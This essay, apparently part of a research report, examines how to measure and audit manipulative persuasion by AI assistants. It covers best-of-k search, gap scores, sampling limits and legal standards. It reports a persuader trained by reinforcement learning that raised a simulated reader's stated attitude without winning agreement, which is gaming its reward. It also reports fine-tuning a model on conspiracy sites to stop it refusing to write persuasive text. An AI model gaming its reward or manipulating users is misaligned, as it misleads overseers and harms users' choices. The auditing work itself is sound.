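The model has a sender, such as a clothing brand, and a receiver, such as a shopper deciding whether to buy a coat. Only the sender knows the state of the world, ω, such as whether the coat is durable. The sender can influence the receiver with a framing, which is the same in every state, and with signals, which depend on the state. A slogan for the whole range is a framing. A discount is a signal if the brand offers it more often on some kinds of coat than on others, because an observant shopper can learn something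 about the coat from it.

A framing c gives the receiver a starting belief μ_c. The researchers call the rule that connects the two the framing-to-belief map and write it as μ_c = ℓ(c). The sender can choose the words but cannot change the map. The sender also decides in advance how likely each signal s will be in each state, written π(s | ω). After seeing a signal, the receiver updates the starting belief by Bayes' rule,

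μ_c(ω | s) = μ_c(ω) π(s | ω) / Σ μ_c(ω′) π(s | ω′), summed over all states ω′

and then takes the best action given the result. Any departure from rationality is therefore in the map from words to starting beliefs. The assistant that said "90% survive" whether or not the operation was safer than the usual treatment was using a framing in this sense.

Suppose first that the signals are fixed and the sender can change only the framing. Dütting and colleagues use a courtroom example to show that a tiny change in the judge's belief can have a large effect on the verdict. A prosecutor recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones. (The paper's text swaps the guilty and innocent cases, but its figures fit this version.) In truth, 67% of defendants are innocent. A judge who knows this and hears a recommendation to convict compares 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.335 for innocence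 with 0.33 for guilt. Innocence is slightly more likely, so the judge always acquits. If the prosecutor's style of argument lowers the judge's starting belief in innocence from 67% to two-thirds, the two sides are equal. The model assumes that ties go in the sender's favour, so the judge convicts whenever the prosecutor recommends it, which is about 66% of the time.

The researchers prove that jumps like this almost always exist when at least one signal can occur in every state. A small error in a simulated reader can therefore mislead a search that relies on it. If the simulated judge's starting belief is wrong by a third of a percentage point, a framing that seems to secure convictions in two-thirds of cases may secure none. The problem is less severe for an assistant with many users. Each user may have a sharp threshold, but the thresholds differ, so a small shift in belief would change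 the decisions of only a few.

The same part of the paper proves that finding the best starting belief is NP-hard, even for a sender who knows the map perfectly and can induce any belief. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A fast way to find the best belief, or even to get arbitrarily close to it, would also solve a kind of game that earlier researchers had proved to be NP-hard, in which a leader commits to a strategy before facing an opponent whose type is unknown.

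The theorem concerns problems with many states, actions and signals, so it matters less for the subscription example. A customer who can only keep or cancel, and who might receive any of three signals, has eight possible ways of responding, and a computer can check them all. If the researcher already has a finite list of framings, the time needed to try them all is proportional to the length of the list. The practical obstacles are the number of possible wordings and the difficulty of predicting each one's effect.

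A sender who can choose the framing and the signals together has an easier problem. Suppose the prosecutor cannot lower the judge's belief in innocence below 67%. The prosecutor can recommend conviction for about 49% of the innocent defendants instead of 50%, and the judge will follow the advice. The conviction rate is still 66%. Because the sender can adjust the signals in this way, a small error in the predicted belief usually reduces the sender's payoff only slightly. Dütting and colleagues prove this for any starting belief that gives every state some probability. They also describe a method that finds a nearly optimal combination in a reasonable time, as long as the receiver accepts slightly imperfect advice.

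For an assistant, the framing is roughly the wording, and the signals are roughly a policy about which facts to mention in which cases. A company controls both, but paraphrases vary only the wording. A search limited to paraphrases therefore understates what the company could do, and it may also be more sensitive to errors in the scorer.

### The advertising experiment

The experiment used an invented outdoor clothing brand, Himalaya, that wanted to attract fashion-conscious shoppers. A language model wrote a slogan and a product description. GPT-5.2 then simulated a typical shopper and estimated how likely the products were to be chic or functional, and durable or not. From these estimates, a program calculated the best discount policy and how much the brand would gain from it. Another language model rated the text's soundness from 0 to 1, to catch invented facts. The score was the brand's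 gain multiplied by this rating. The writing model received the score, the reasons for it and a description of the changes since the last version, then wrote another version.

The search began with Patagonia's own text for its outerwear. Both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 found versions with higher scores. Claude made bigger changes between rounds and ended with a better score than GPT-5.2, which mostly made light edits. Neither reached the score that would be possible if words could produce any belief. The "most persuasive reply" therefore depends on which model did the searching as well as on the scorer, which matters to anyone using a search as a standard of comparison.

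Multiplying a text's profitability by its soundness rating discourages false claims but doesn't rule them out. A text with a soundness rating of 0.5 still scores higher than a perfectly sound one if it is more than twice as profitable. A study of manipulation would need a firm cut-off for soundness.

To check the simulated shopper, the researchers had 55 people read the Patagonia text and say, for pairs of the four kinds of product, which kind the target shopper would think more likely. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the beliefs that the researchers inferred from these answers. This is encouraging, but the check covered only the search's starting text. Checking the winning texts was more important, because repeated revision tends to produce text that the simulated shopper overrates.

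### Training a model to persuade

A developer can also search for persuasive replies during training, so that nobody needs to choose among candidates later. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Minqian Liu and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce replies that earn a reward. Their persuader, a small model with 4 billion parameters, earned a reward when the simulated reader accepted its proposal, and smaller rewards when the reader became more likely to answer "yes" to questions such as whether it was growing more open to the idea.

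In 120 test conversations, the simulated reader fully accepted the trained model's proposal 52.5% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the models that had only received instructions, reached 25.8%. When other language models played the reader, the trained model's rate ranged from 45% to 75%.

Another version of the training gave the questions twice as much weight. The simulated reader's answers were about as favourable as before, but the reader accepted the proposal only 30% of the time. The persuader had learned to improve the reader's stated attitude without getting a decision. An auditor who scored the two persuaders with those questions would rate them about equally, even though one was much better at getting agreement.

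*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested how training changes a language model's persuasiveness, using 835 people who read texts about ten political issues. The researchers first trained a small Llama model on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing to write persuasive text. Further training on persuasive arguments increased its effect on attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. They then trained it on pairs of arguments for the same claim, to favour whichever had changed people's minds more. This stage, the closest to a search, added almost nothing (0.03 standard deviations).

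These results are hard to reconcile with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, who gained little by training on successful conversations and much more by selecting replies. The models had different starting points, and one already trained on text from conspiracy websites may have had more room to improve through training on good arguments. Dalmiere and colleagues also found that texts by GPT-4 changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did, whereas single messages by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6 to 7 points in the larger study. The evidence so far does not show which kind of training does most to make a model persuasive.

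A small gain from best-of-k selection doesn't show that an assistant's ordinary replies are unpersuasive. If a company has already trained its assistant to persuade, all the candidates will be persuasive and choosing among them will add little. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.76 points without any selection, more than either Llama model did with selection.

### How the winner compares with the most manipulative reply

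A search gives a lower bound on how persuasive a reply could be. Suppose the assistant's possible replies lead 45% of readers on average to keep the subscription, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the scorer's correlation with the true effects is 0.5. By the formula above, choosing the best of 100 candidates would produce a reply that keeps about 55% of readers. The actual reply keeps 62%, so a company could not use the search to argue that 55% was the most its assistant could achieve.

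Even the lower bound holds only for the scorer that measured it. If 55% of new readers keep the subscription after seeing the winning reply, then at least one reply is that effective for similar readers, apart from sampling error. If the 55% came from a simulated reader, real people may respond much less. For instance, Moore and colleagues could sway a simulated reader by repetition alone, so a search guided by that reader could easily end with a reply that repeats itself. The lower bound also depends on when the effect is measured. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinion remained after a month, and a reward model trained on immediate changes cannot learn which replies have lasting effects.

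The most persuasive reply is also not necessarily the most manipulative. In the earlier example, accurate information about a real discount persuaded people without producing a large gap between real and idealised readers. If the discount were big enough that 78% of real readers and 75% of idealised ones kept the subscription, a search would select that reply over the one that persuaded 62%, although its gap score would be only 0.03.

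The two rankings agree when every candidate is a faithful paraphrase and the wording gives the reader no further information, because the idealised reader's figure is the same for all of them. Freely sampled replies state different facts, so the rankings can differ.

The success of the information prompt is a real example of this difficulty. People may have changed their minds because they learned something relevant, which is what rational persuasion is supposed to achieve. But many of the claims were false, which a gap score cannot detect. A search for the most manipulative reply would have to look for a large gap score and check the facts separately. Its scorer would also have to predict how both real people and an idealised reader respond.

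## What a finite set of replies leaves out

A search looks for the most persuasive reply in the alternative set, and the excess depends on the reply with the lowest gap score. Such extreme replies are often rare, so a sample of 20 or 50 candidates can easily contain neither.

### The chance of missing a kind of reply

Suppose a model gives a certain kind of reply with probability p. In the subscription example, this could be a plain answer that lists the facts without appealing to the user's fear of losing something. One draw misses it with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, these probabilities multiply, so n draws all miss it with probability

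(1 − p)^n

| Probability of this kind of reply | 12 draws miss it | 20 draws miss it | 100 draws miss it | Draws needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 12% | under 0.1% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 36% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 89% | 82% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 2,995 |

The last column is roughly 3/p. The formula is useful only for kinds of reply, because almost any exact wording of a long reply has a probability close to zero. The auditor has to define the kind before looking at the sample, because one can always think afterwards of some kind of reply that the sample lacks.

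In the earlier example, the third subscription reply turned up about once in 100 draws, and missing it lowered the actual reply's excess from 0.26 to 0.17. A sample of 50 misses it 61% of the time, so over many repetitions an auditor would get an average excess of about 0.21. If the gap scores are correct, missing a reply can lower the excess but never raise it, because removing replies from a set never lowers its minimum gap score.

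An auditor can use the same formula to put an upper limit on the probability of a kind of reply that never appeared in the sample. Suppose none of 20 draws is a plain answer. Setting (1 − p)^20 equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 0.14. If the true probability were higher, 20 misses in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the probability is below about 14%. The assistant could still be giving one customer in eight a plain answer. With 50 draws the limit falls to about 6%, and with 300 to about 1%.

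These figures hold only for independent draws, so they do not apply to a batch of paraphrases that a model writes in response to one request.

Conclusions from sampled replies apply only to the distribution that was sampled. If none of 20 replies drawn with the company's retention instruction gives a plain answer, the same model might still answer plainly 18 times in 20 without the instruction. Drawing more replies with the instruction cannot show whether it would, and even a million draws will not include a reply that the nucleus sampling threshold excludes.

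### Why a rare reply is also hard to score

Even if a sample contains the reply that matters, the scorer still has to recognise it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how rarity and scorer error combine. (Their N is the k in best-of-k.) They compare the reply that a selection method picks with the replies of a better assistant, such as one that always sends the best kind of reply. Writing π(y) for the probability that the sampled model gives reply y, and π*(y) for the better assistant's probability, their coverage coefficient is

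C = Σ π*(y) · π*(y) / π(y), summed over all replies y

Suppose the better assistant sends only one kind of reply, with the same mix of wordings as the sampled model, and the sampled model gives that kind with probability p. Every ratio in the sum is then 1/p, so the coefficient C is also 1/p, and a larger C means worse coverage. C is 20 for a kind of reply that appears 5% of the time and 1,000 for one that appears 0.1% of the time.

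They measure the scorer's error, ε², as the average squared difference between a reply's score and its true effect, over the replies that the model ordinarily gives. They prove that for any selection method, and for any C of at least 16 that the model allows, there are cases in which the chosen reply falls short of the better assistant's by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²)

The bound exists because a scorer can have a low average error and still be badly wrong about rare replies. Suppose its typical error ε is 4 percentage points, so its average squared error ε² is 0.0016. If one kind of reply makes up 1% of the distribution, the scorer could be wrong by 40 points on all such replies and right about everything else, and its average squared error would still be 0.01 × 0.16 = 0.0016. With C at 100, the bound is a quarter of those 40 points, or 10 points. With C at 20, it is about 4.5 points.

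This bound is a worst case, so a particular audit may do much better. But more sampling can't remove it, because the missing information is about the scorer's errors. An auditor can reduce these errors by testing rare replies in experiments with people, as in the retests described earlier.

### How more candidates can make the choice worse

Huang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how far best-of-k falls short. Apart from constants and a logarithm, it is the sum of two terms:

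C / k + √(k · ε²)

As k grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good reply, but the second term grows because the sample is also more likely to contain a reply that the scorer badly overrates. The shortfall does grow in this way in some constructed cases.

Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a bizarre threat that drives customers away, but the scorer rates it above everything else. The assistant then sends the threat whenever it is among the candidates, which happens 1.2% of the time with 12 candidates and 63% of the time with 1,000.

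Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern in an experiment with school-level maths problems. As k grew, the chosen answers' reward model scores kept rising, but their accuracy rose and then fell. The best k depends on C and ε, which an auditor rarely knows for a particular question.

Searching for the baseline has this problem too, because choosing the reply with the lowest gap score is best-of-k selection with the ranking reversed. A larger sample makes the auditor less likely to miss the honest alternative but more likely to pick a reply whose gap score the scorer has underestimated. The two errors push the excess in opposite directions, but they may not cancel.

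Huang and colleagues propose an alternative to always picking the top-scoring reply. Their method subtracts a threshold from each score, then picks a reply with a probability proportional to the model's own probability times whatever remains. This limits how much the method can favour any rare reply, and they prove that its guarantee does not weaken as k grows. The limit is useful to a company that wants reliable replies but less useful to an auditor, because the plain answer may be rare.

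### Beating a fresh draw

Researchers often report a search's success as a win rate, which is how often the chosen reply beats another reply. If the scorer makes no errors and there are no ties, the win rate against a fresh draw from the same model depends only on k. Suppose someone draws k + 1 replies and sets one aside at random. The best of them all is equally likely to be any of the k + 1, so it is among the remaining k with probability

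k / (k + 1)

The best candidate's win rate is at most 92% for 12 candidates, 95% for 20 and 99% for 100. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves this limit, and also that ties lower the win rate when they count as half a win. If a model gives the same reply 80% of the time and that reply is also the best one, the win rate cannot rise above 60%, however many candidates the model generates. Ties and near-ties matter for the frontier models in the persuasion experiments because their candidates may have varied little.

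The best of 20 replies beats a fresh one 95% of the time, however much or little the replies differ in persuasiveness. This is true whether the share of readers each reply would lead to keep the subscription ranges from 10% to 90% or only from 36% to 37%, where the best reply wins by less than a percentage point. A high win rate therefore does not show that the winner is manipulative, or even that it is noticeably more persuasive than the others.

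A researcher learns even less by using the same scorer both to choose the best reply and to compare it with a fresh one. A scorer that assigned random numbers would also rate its chosen reply above a fresh one 95% of the time, even though readers would have no preference between the two.

If the actual reply is drawn from the same distribution as 20 alternatives, it will have the highest gap score of the 21 about 5% of the time by chance. Among 1,000 harmless replies, about 48 would score highest in their own sets.

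### What win rates leave out

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, take a more favourable view of best-of-k than Huang and colleagues do. They point out that most reward models learn from comparisons between two replies, so the exact size of a score may mean little. They therefore measure success by win rate, and the scorer's error by how often it prefers the worse of two ordinary replies.

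With these measures, they prove that best-of-k with a well-chosen k is as good as any method can be in the worst case, apart from a logarithmic factor. But best-of-k still gets worse when k is too large. To address this, they choose at random from a top fraction of the candidates, such as the top 5%, instead of always taking the top-ranked one. The guarantee for this version doesn't weaken as the number of candidates grows.

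One of their examples shows that a perfect scorer does not remove the need to sample. Replies are spread evenly along a line, and only those in a region of probability 1/M are good. All k draws miss that region with probability (1 − 1/M)^k, which leaves the scorer no good reply to choose and puts the win rate 50 percentage points below the ideal. The number of draws needed to keep the average loss to 5 percentage points is roughly proportional to M. It is about 45 when M is 20 and about 2,300 when M is 1,000.

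The two papers are compatible because a rare reply with a very large effect changes the average effect much more than the win rate. Suppose one reply in 1,000 would lead 95% of readers to keep the subscription, while the best of the others would lead 62% to keep it. The 62% reply beats a newly sampled reply 99.9% of the time. Replacing it with the 95% reply raises the win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points but raises the share of readers who keep the subscription by 33 percentage points.

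The measure Huang and colleagues use seems closer to what judging manipulation requires, because gap scores and the excess depend on the size of an effect. A proof that best-of-k is nearly optimal for win rate does not show that it finds the most extreme replies.

### How similar sampled replies are

If a model's replies resemble one another, a few common kinds take up most of the probability and the rest are hard to find. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this resemblance using 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as one for a motto for a social media page. They drew 50 replies to each request from each of 25 models, at a temperature of 1 and a nucleus threshold of 0.9. They then used a program to turn each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical.

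In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 replies to a request was above 0.8. Replies to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Replies from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82, and two models from the Qwen family produced exactly the same motto. With a decoding method designed to increase variety, at a temperature of 2, 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

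Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that replies to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, since any two sensible answers to one question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They examined pairs of replies, collected by Jiang and colleagues, that answered the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8 for similarity, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. Ordinary pairs of replies to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

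Nobody has yet compared the models with people answering the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot on a crowd-working site, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

For an auditor, the criticism matters more than the exact size of the effect, because a high similarity score doesn't show that two replies affect readers in the same way. If a metaphor about a river and one about a thief can score above 0.8 for similarity, so can a plain answer about a subscription and one that opens with what the user stands to lose.

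Labelling the content of each reply shows more clearly what a small sample misses. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time, 50 from each of 15 models, and had a language model label what each reply compared time to. One reply could contain several comparisons. The table applies the formula for missed replies to random draws from this collection.

| Time compared to | Share of replies | 20 draws miss it | 100 draws miss it |
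|---|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | almost never | almost never |
| A weaver | 13.6% | 5% | almost never |
| A glacier | 2.9% | 55% | 5% |
| A book | 0.9% | 83% | 39% |

Another 23 comparisons each appeared in fewer than seven replies. Much of this variety came from five models that often gave a list of metaphors instead of one. Of the 37 comparisons in the collection, 26 appeared only in such lists. A sample from a model that always gives a single metaphor might contain few comparisons other than rivers. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so other requests may produce a wider range.

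### Changing the prompt or the model

An auditor who suspects that a sample is too narrow can change the distribution instead of drawing more from it. Suppose a plain answer has a 0.1% chance of appearing with the company's prompt and a 50% chance with a prompt that asks for disinterested advice. Sixty draws with the company's prompt would miss it 94% of the time. Thirty draws with each prompt would miss it about one time in a billion.

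A new prompt helps only if it changes the content that matters. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The poet prompt raised the replies' effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions their numerical representations vary along, from 17 to 29 on average within a single model and from 44 to 120 across all 15 models. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies that could be classified.

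However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. The labelling model also left far more replies unclassified than before, which makes the count less reliable. Prompts that only ask for originality may therefore vary the wording without adding many new messages. An auditor would probably do better to ask directly for the missing kind of reply, such as the case for cancelling.

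Replies from added prompts can provide a better baseline, but the auditor should keep them separate and estimate frequencies only from the original sample.

Adding other models can help when one company has trained its assistant not to give the honest answer. It helps less when the models share the same habits. If each of five models gives a plain answer 1% of the time, 20 draws from each will miss it 37% of the time, just as often as 100 draws from one of them. This is a real concern because models are similar, and Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not produce real diversity when their training overlaps. Commercial assistants might all tend to give replies that keep the customer, which is another reason to include replies from human advisers.

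### Estimating what is still unseen

Statisticians can estimate how much of a distribution a sample has missed by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of draws. This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. Suppose an auditor sorts 20 replies into kinds and finds 12 that open with a loss, four that list benefits, two that offer a discount, one that recommends a cheaper plan and one that compares competitors. Two kinds appear once, so the estimated probability that the next reply will be of a new kind is 2/20, or 10%.

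The share of sampled replies whose kind appears only once estimates the probability that the next reply will be of a new kind. After n draws, that probability is, on average, the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all kinds, where p is the probability of each kind. A kind with probability p appears exactly once in n + 1 draws with probability (n + 1) · p(1 − p)^n. Dividing by n + 1 gives the same term, so the expected share of single appearances in n + 1 draws equals the expected unseen probability after n, as *Forking* (2026) sets out. In practice, people use the n draws they have, which makes little difference unless n is small.

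The estimate is rough when the sample is small. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its worst-case average squared error is about 0.61/n for n draws. For 20 draws, that is a typical error of about 17 percentage points, which is larger than the 10% in the example. McAllester and Ortiz proved a bound in 2003, restated in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), that gives a margin of error for any chosen confidence level. At 95% confidence, the margin for 20 draws is more than 100 percentage points, so it excludes no possible value, and the margin for 1,000 draws is still about 16 points.

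The estimate can also be misleading at the extremes. If all 20 replies are of the same kind, the estimated probability of unseen kinds is zero because no kind appears exactly once. Yet under the confidence limit derived earlier, other kinds could still have a combined probability of up to 14%. If all 20 replies are of different kinds, the estimate is 100%, and the corresponding formula for the total number of kinds fails because it divides by zero.

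In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models' answers to factual questions. They grouped two answers together if each entailed the other, and found that samples of the usual size, such as 10, made the answers look less varied than samples of 100 did. Their improved estimate combines Good–Turing with a measure of how strongly the answers entail one another, so it still gives a result when every answer is different.

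In a later test, *Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several estimates of the number of meanings with the number found in 100 draws. With 10 draws, counting the observed meanings was off by 3.65 on average. Good–Turing reduced the error to 3.30, and the paper's own method reduced it to 3.01. With 50 draws, the errors were 1.54, 1.43 and 1.14, so drawing 40 more replies helped much more than using a better formula. The reference count was also incomplete, because a meaning that has a 1% chance of appearing in each reply has more than a one-in-three chance of being missed in 100 draws.

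Grouping replies by meaning is questionable for studying manipulation because it can ignore differences in framing. "90% survive" and "10% die" entail each other, so they would go in the same group. An auditor who cares about framing has to group replies by features that might influence readers, such as whether they open with a loss, how certain they sound and which options they mention. The estimate of what the sample missed then depends on that list of features, and it doesn't account for any feature nobody thought to include.

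Even a perfect estimate of the unseen probability would not show how the unseen replies affect readers. The third subscription reply is rare, but it matters because it has the lowest gap score. An equally rare reply with a gap score of 0.20 would not change the excess.

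## What the comparisons can prove

An auditor who has scored a set of replies to the subscription question might draw any of four conclusions that sound similar but need different evidence. Here, "less exploitative" means having a lower gap score.

| Claim | What would establish it | Can a sample do it? |
|---|---|---|
| A less exploitative admissible reply was available | One such reply | Yes |
| No less exploitative admissible reply was available | Every admissible reply | No |
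| The assistant usually sends milder replies than this one | A random sample of its replies | Yes, with a margin of error |
| This reply is manipulative | A standard, and evidence that the reply fails it | Not by itself |

The claim in the top row is a claim of existence, so one example is enough to prove it. The third subscription reply is such an example because it is true, answers the question, and has a gap score of 0.06, compared with 0.32 for the actual reply. It does not need to have been drawn at random. The company can still argue that the reply was inadmissible or unavailable, or that its score is wrong, but not that the auditor looked at too few replies.

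The company would have a much harder time proving that its own reply was the least exploitative one available, because no sample can rule out a milder reply. Finding none among 300 sampled replies would show only that the assistant rarely gives them, and finding even one would refute the claim.

A company can sometimes put an upper limit on a reply's excess without listing the alternatives. Suppose the admissibility rules exclude replies with gap scores below zero, because those push readers away from what the speaker wants. No admissible alternative can then score below zero, so a reply's excess can't be larger than its own gap score. A reply with a gap score of 0.04, for example, has an excess of at most 0.04. For the actual reply the limit is 0.32, which is too high to clear it of manipulation.

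Ordinary statistics can estimate how unusual a reply is. If 90 of 100 random draws have lower gap scores than the actual reply, the true share of possible replies with lower scores is probably between 83% and 94%. That makes the reply unusually pushy for this assistant, but it could still be harmless if the assistant is usually very mild.

### Why a sample understates the excess

Let A be the full alternative set and S a smaller set taken from it that includes the actual reply r. Every reply in S is also in A, so the lowest gap score in A is either the same as the lowest in S or lower. Subtracting each from the gap score of r gives

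excess of r within S ≤ excess of r within A

An auditor who had seen only the actual and second replies could therefore have correctly reported that the excess was at least 0.17. Adding the third reply raises that lower bound to 0.26.

This makes the test one-sided. If a regulator set a limit of 0.20, a sample excess of 0.26 would show that the reply was over the limit, but an excess of 0.17 would not show whether it was.

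The inequality holds only if everything in S belongs in A. The false reply about doubled prices, which should not have been in S, raised the excess to 0.37. The scores also have to be exact, because noise tends to inflate the excess and a noisy figure is therefore not a reliable lower bound.

Retesting with new readers restores the bound, because it compares the actual reply with one chosen alternative instead of with the lowest score in the set. For any admissible reply r′,

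gap(r) − gap(r′) ≤ excess(r)

Suppose the auditor retests the third reply and the actual reply on 500 new readers each. If 36% keep the subscription after reading the third reply and 62% after reading the actual one, the difference is 26 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3. Because the two replies give the same facts, an idealised reader would respond equally to both. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the excess is at least 21 points. This is true even if some other reply has a still lower gap score.

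### The best of a bad set

If two pushier replies, with gap scores of 0.35 and 0.40, replace the second and third, the actual reply becomes the best of the three and its excess falls to zero. Its gap score is still 0.32, and 62% of its readers still keep the subscription.

A reply can also rank last when all the replies are nearly harmless, for example when its gap score is 0.03 and the others score 0.01 and 0.02. Adding the same amount to every gap score changes neither the ranking nor the excess, so scores of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 give the same results as 0.32, 0.35 and 0.40. A gap score of zero means that real and idealised readers respond alike, but locating that zero requires knowing how an idealised reader would respond.

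Models that learn from pairwise comparisons have the same limitation. Many of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each reply i a score s_i and predicts that it will beat reply j with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

When people choose the more manipulative of two replies, scores of 2 and 1 mean that they will pick the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 mean the same. More comparisons would give a more precise estimate of the difference between the scores, but they would never show the score at which manipulation begins. To find that score, the researcher needs an anchor, a point on the scale whose meaning doesn't depend on which other replies are in the set.

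### Three simple anchors

One possible baseline is what people do when they receive no message, but a comparison with it measures every kind of influence, including that of good information. Suppose 40% of users would keep the subscription if the assistant said nothing. The actual reply raises that figure by 22 points. The earlier reply about a real discount, which 58% of real readers accepted, raises it by 18 points, though its gap score was only 0.08. Silence may not be neutral either, since a subscription that renews automatically continues if nobody mentions it.

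The best truthful reply is a more demanding anchor. The excess uses this anchor, comparing the actual reply with the admissible reply that has the lowest gap score. This assumes that the auditor can find that reply, which no sample guarantees, and that falling short of it is a fault. Hardly anyone gives the best possible answer to every question, so a fair rule would have to allow some shortfall. Choosing whether to allow five points or 20 means deciding how much care speakers owe their readers.

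In the third approach, used for the paraphrase comparisons, readers should respond equally to equivalent wordings, so zero means no difference in their responses. This assumes that the choice of wording gives readers no relevant information. The approach also cannot detect a fault that all the wordings share.

Even harmless rewordings may shift people's answers a little. *Compared to What?* (2026) addresses a similar problem in testing how language models respond to prompt changes. It likens choosing a baseline to choosing an experiment's control condition, and paraphrasing to a placebo. Its method compares the effect of the change under study with the effect of paraphrases that alter a similar share of the tokens. An auditor could do the same with human readers. If between 33% and 39% of readers kept the subscription after reading each ordinary rewording of the third reply, a result of 40%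 for another version would be unremarkable, but 62% would need explaining.

### What readers would endorse with full information

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), the philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes a standard that depends on the reader instead of on other messages. By this standard, a statement is manipulative if it tends to move people's behaviour further from what they would endorse in "semi-ideal conditions" for making a choice. A person is in these conditions after seeing all the relevant information available to humanity, such as what is on the public internet, and having enough time to think, given how hard the choice is.

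By this test, a statement is manipulative if it tends to make the person choose something other than what they would have chosen without the speaker's intervention, and if, in semi-ideal conditions, they would consider that new choice worse for someone in their actual circumstances. Their actual circumstances matter because a fully informed person doesn't need to look anything up, but might well advise their less informed self to do so.

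Suppose 40% of users would keep the subscription with no message, and only 20% would endorse keeping it once they had seen everything relevant, including the company's cheaper plan. The actual reply raises the average from 40% to 62%, further from 20%. The third reply lowers it to 36%, slightly closer to 20%. Judged by these averages, the actual reply is manipulative and the third is not. The auditor did not need a set of alternative replies to determine this.

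People in semi-ideal conditions know much more than the real reader but may still reason badly, unlike the idealised reader used in the gap score. This standard therefore reveals the omitted cheaper plan and the false claim about prices, which the gap score does not detect. Researchers can also approximate it with real people, much as a deliberative poll does.

Tarsney avoids assuming good reasoning because someone would then have to decide which beliefs and choices are rational. A developer with that power might hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects to protect a justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. Tarsney's standard depends instead on what people would themselves endorse after seeing the evidence.

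However, comparing a reply only with no intervention misses some bad replies. Suppose a reply leaves out the most useful fact, that a cheaper plan exists, and lowers the share of people who keep the subscription from 40% to 38%. A reply that mentioned the plan would have lowered it to 20%. The definition does not count the incomplete reply as manipulative, because it moves people slightly closer to what they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, where they are well informed. Comparing it with the other replies the assistant could have sent would reveal the 18-point difference, and so how much closer the assistant could have brought them.

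The definition can also be too strict. By Tarsney's definition, an honest remark that the service costs less than its competitors is manipulative if it tends to persuade people to keep subscriptions they would cancel on reflection, whatever the speaker intended. Tarsney defends higher standards for AI than for people, partly because AI can produce persuasive messages on a huge scale and partly because it is hard to establish what a language model believes or intends. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) similarly argues that accounts of manipulation as intentional trickery suit cases in which a person uses AI to deceive someone, but fit poorly when manipulative influence emerges without anyone intending it.

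Tarsney does not expect anyone to measure all this routinely. Evaluating even one model would take thousands of hours of human work, and companies can cheaply train new variants. Tarsney instead proposes a separate AI system that flags misleading statements and supplies the missing context, perhaps trained on the results of a smaller number of careful human studies.

### The test in European law

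Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act sets a legal standard for harmful manipulation, and has applied since 2 February 2025 (Radel-Cormann, *Prohibited AI practices*, 2025). It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they "would not have otherwise taken", and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Companies that break the rule risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

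The European Commission explains how it interprets these conditions in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over interpretation, according to the Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

The law makes a comparison that the guidelines describe in several ways. One passage, about deceptive content, compares people's behavior with how they would have behaved if they had never been exposed to the system or its output. Another refers to decisions they would not have made without the manipulative technique, and a third to decisions they might not have made if fully aware of the influences on them. For the subscription reply, the first comparison is with the 40% of people who would keep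 the subscription if they saw no message. The second is with the share who would keep it after reading the same facts without the loss-framed opening, which is nearer 36%. For the third, researchers would have to tell readers what the opening was designed to do.

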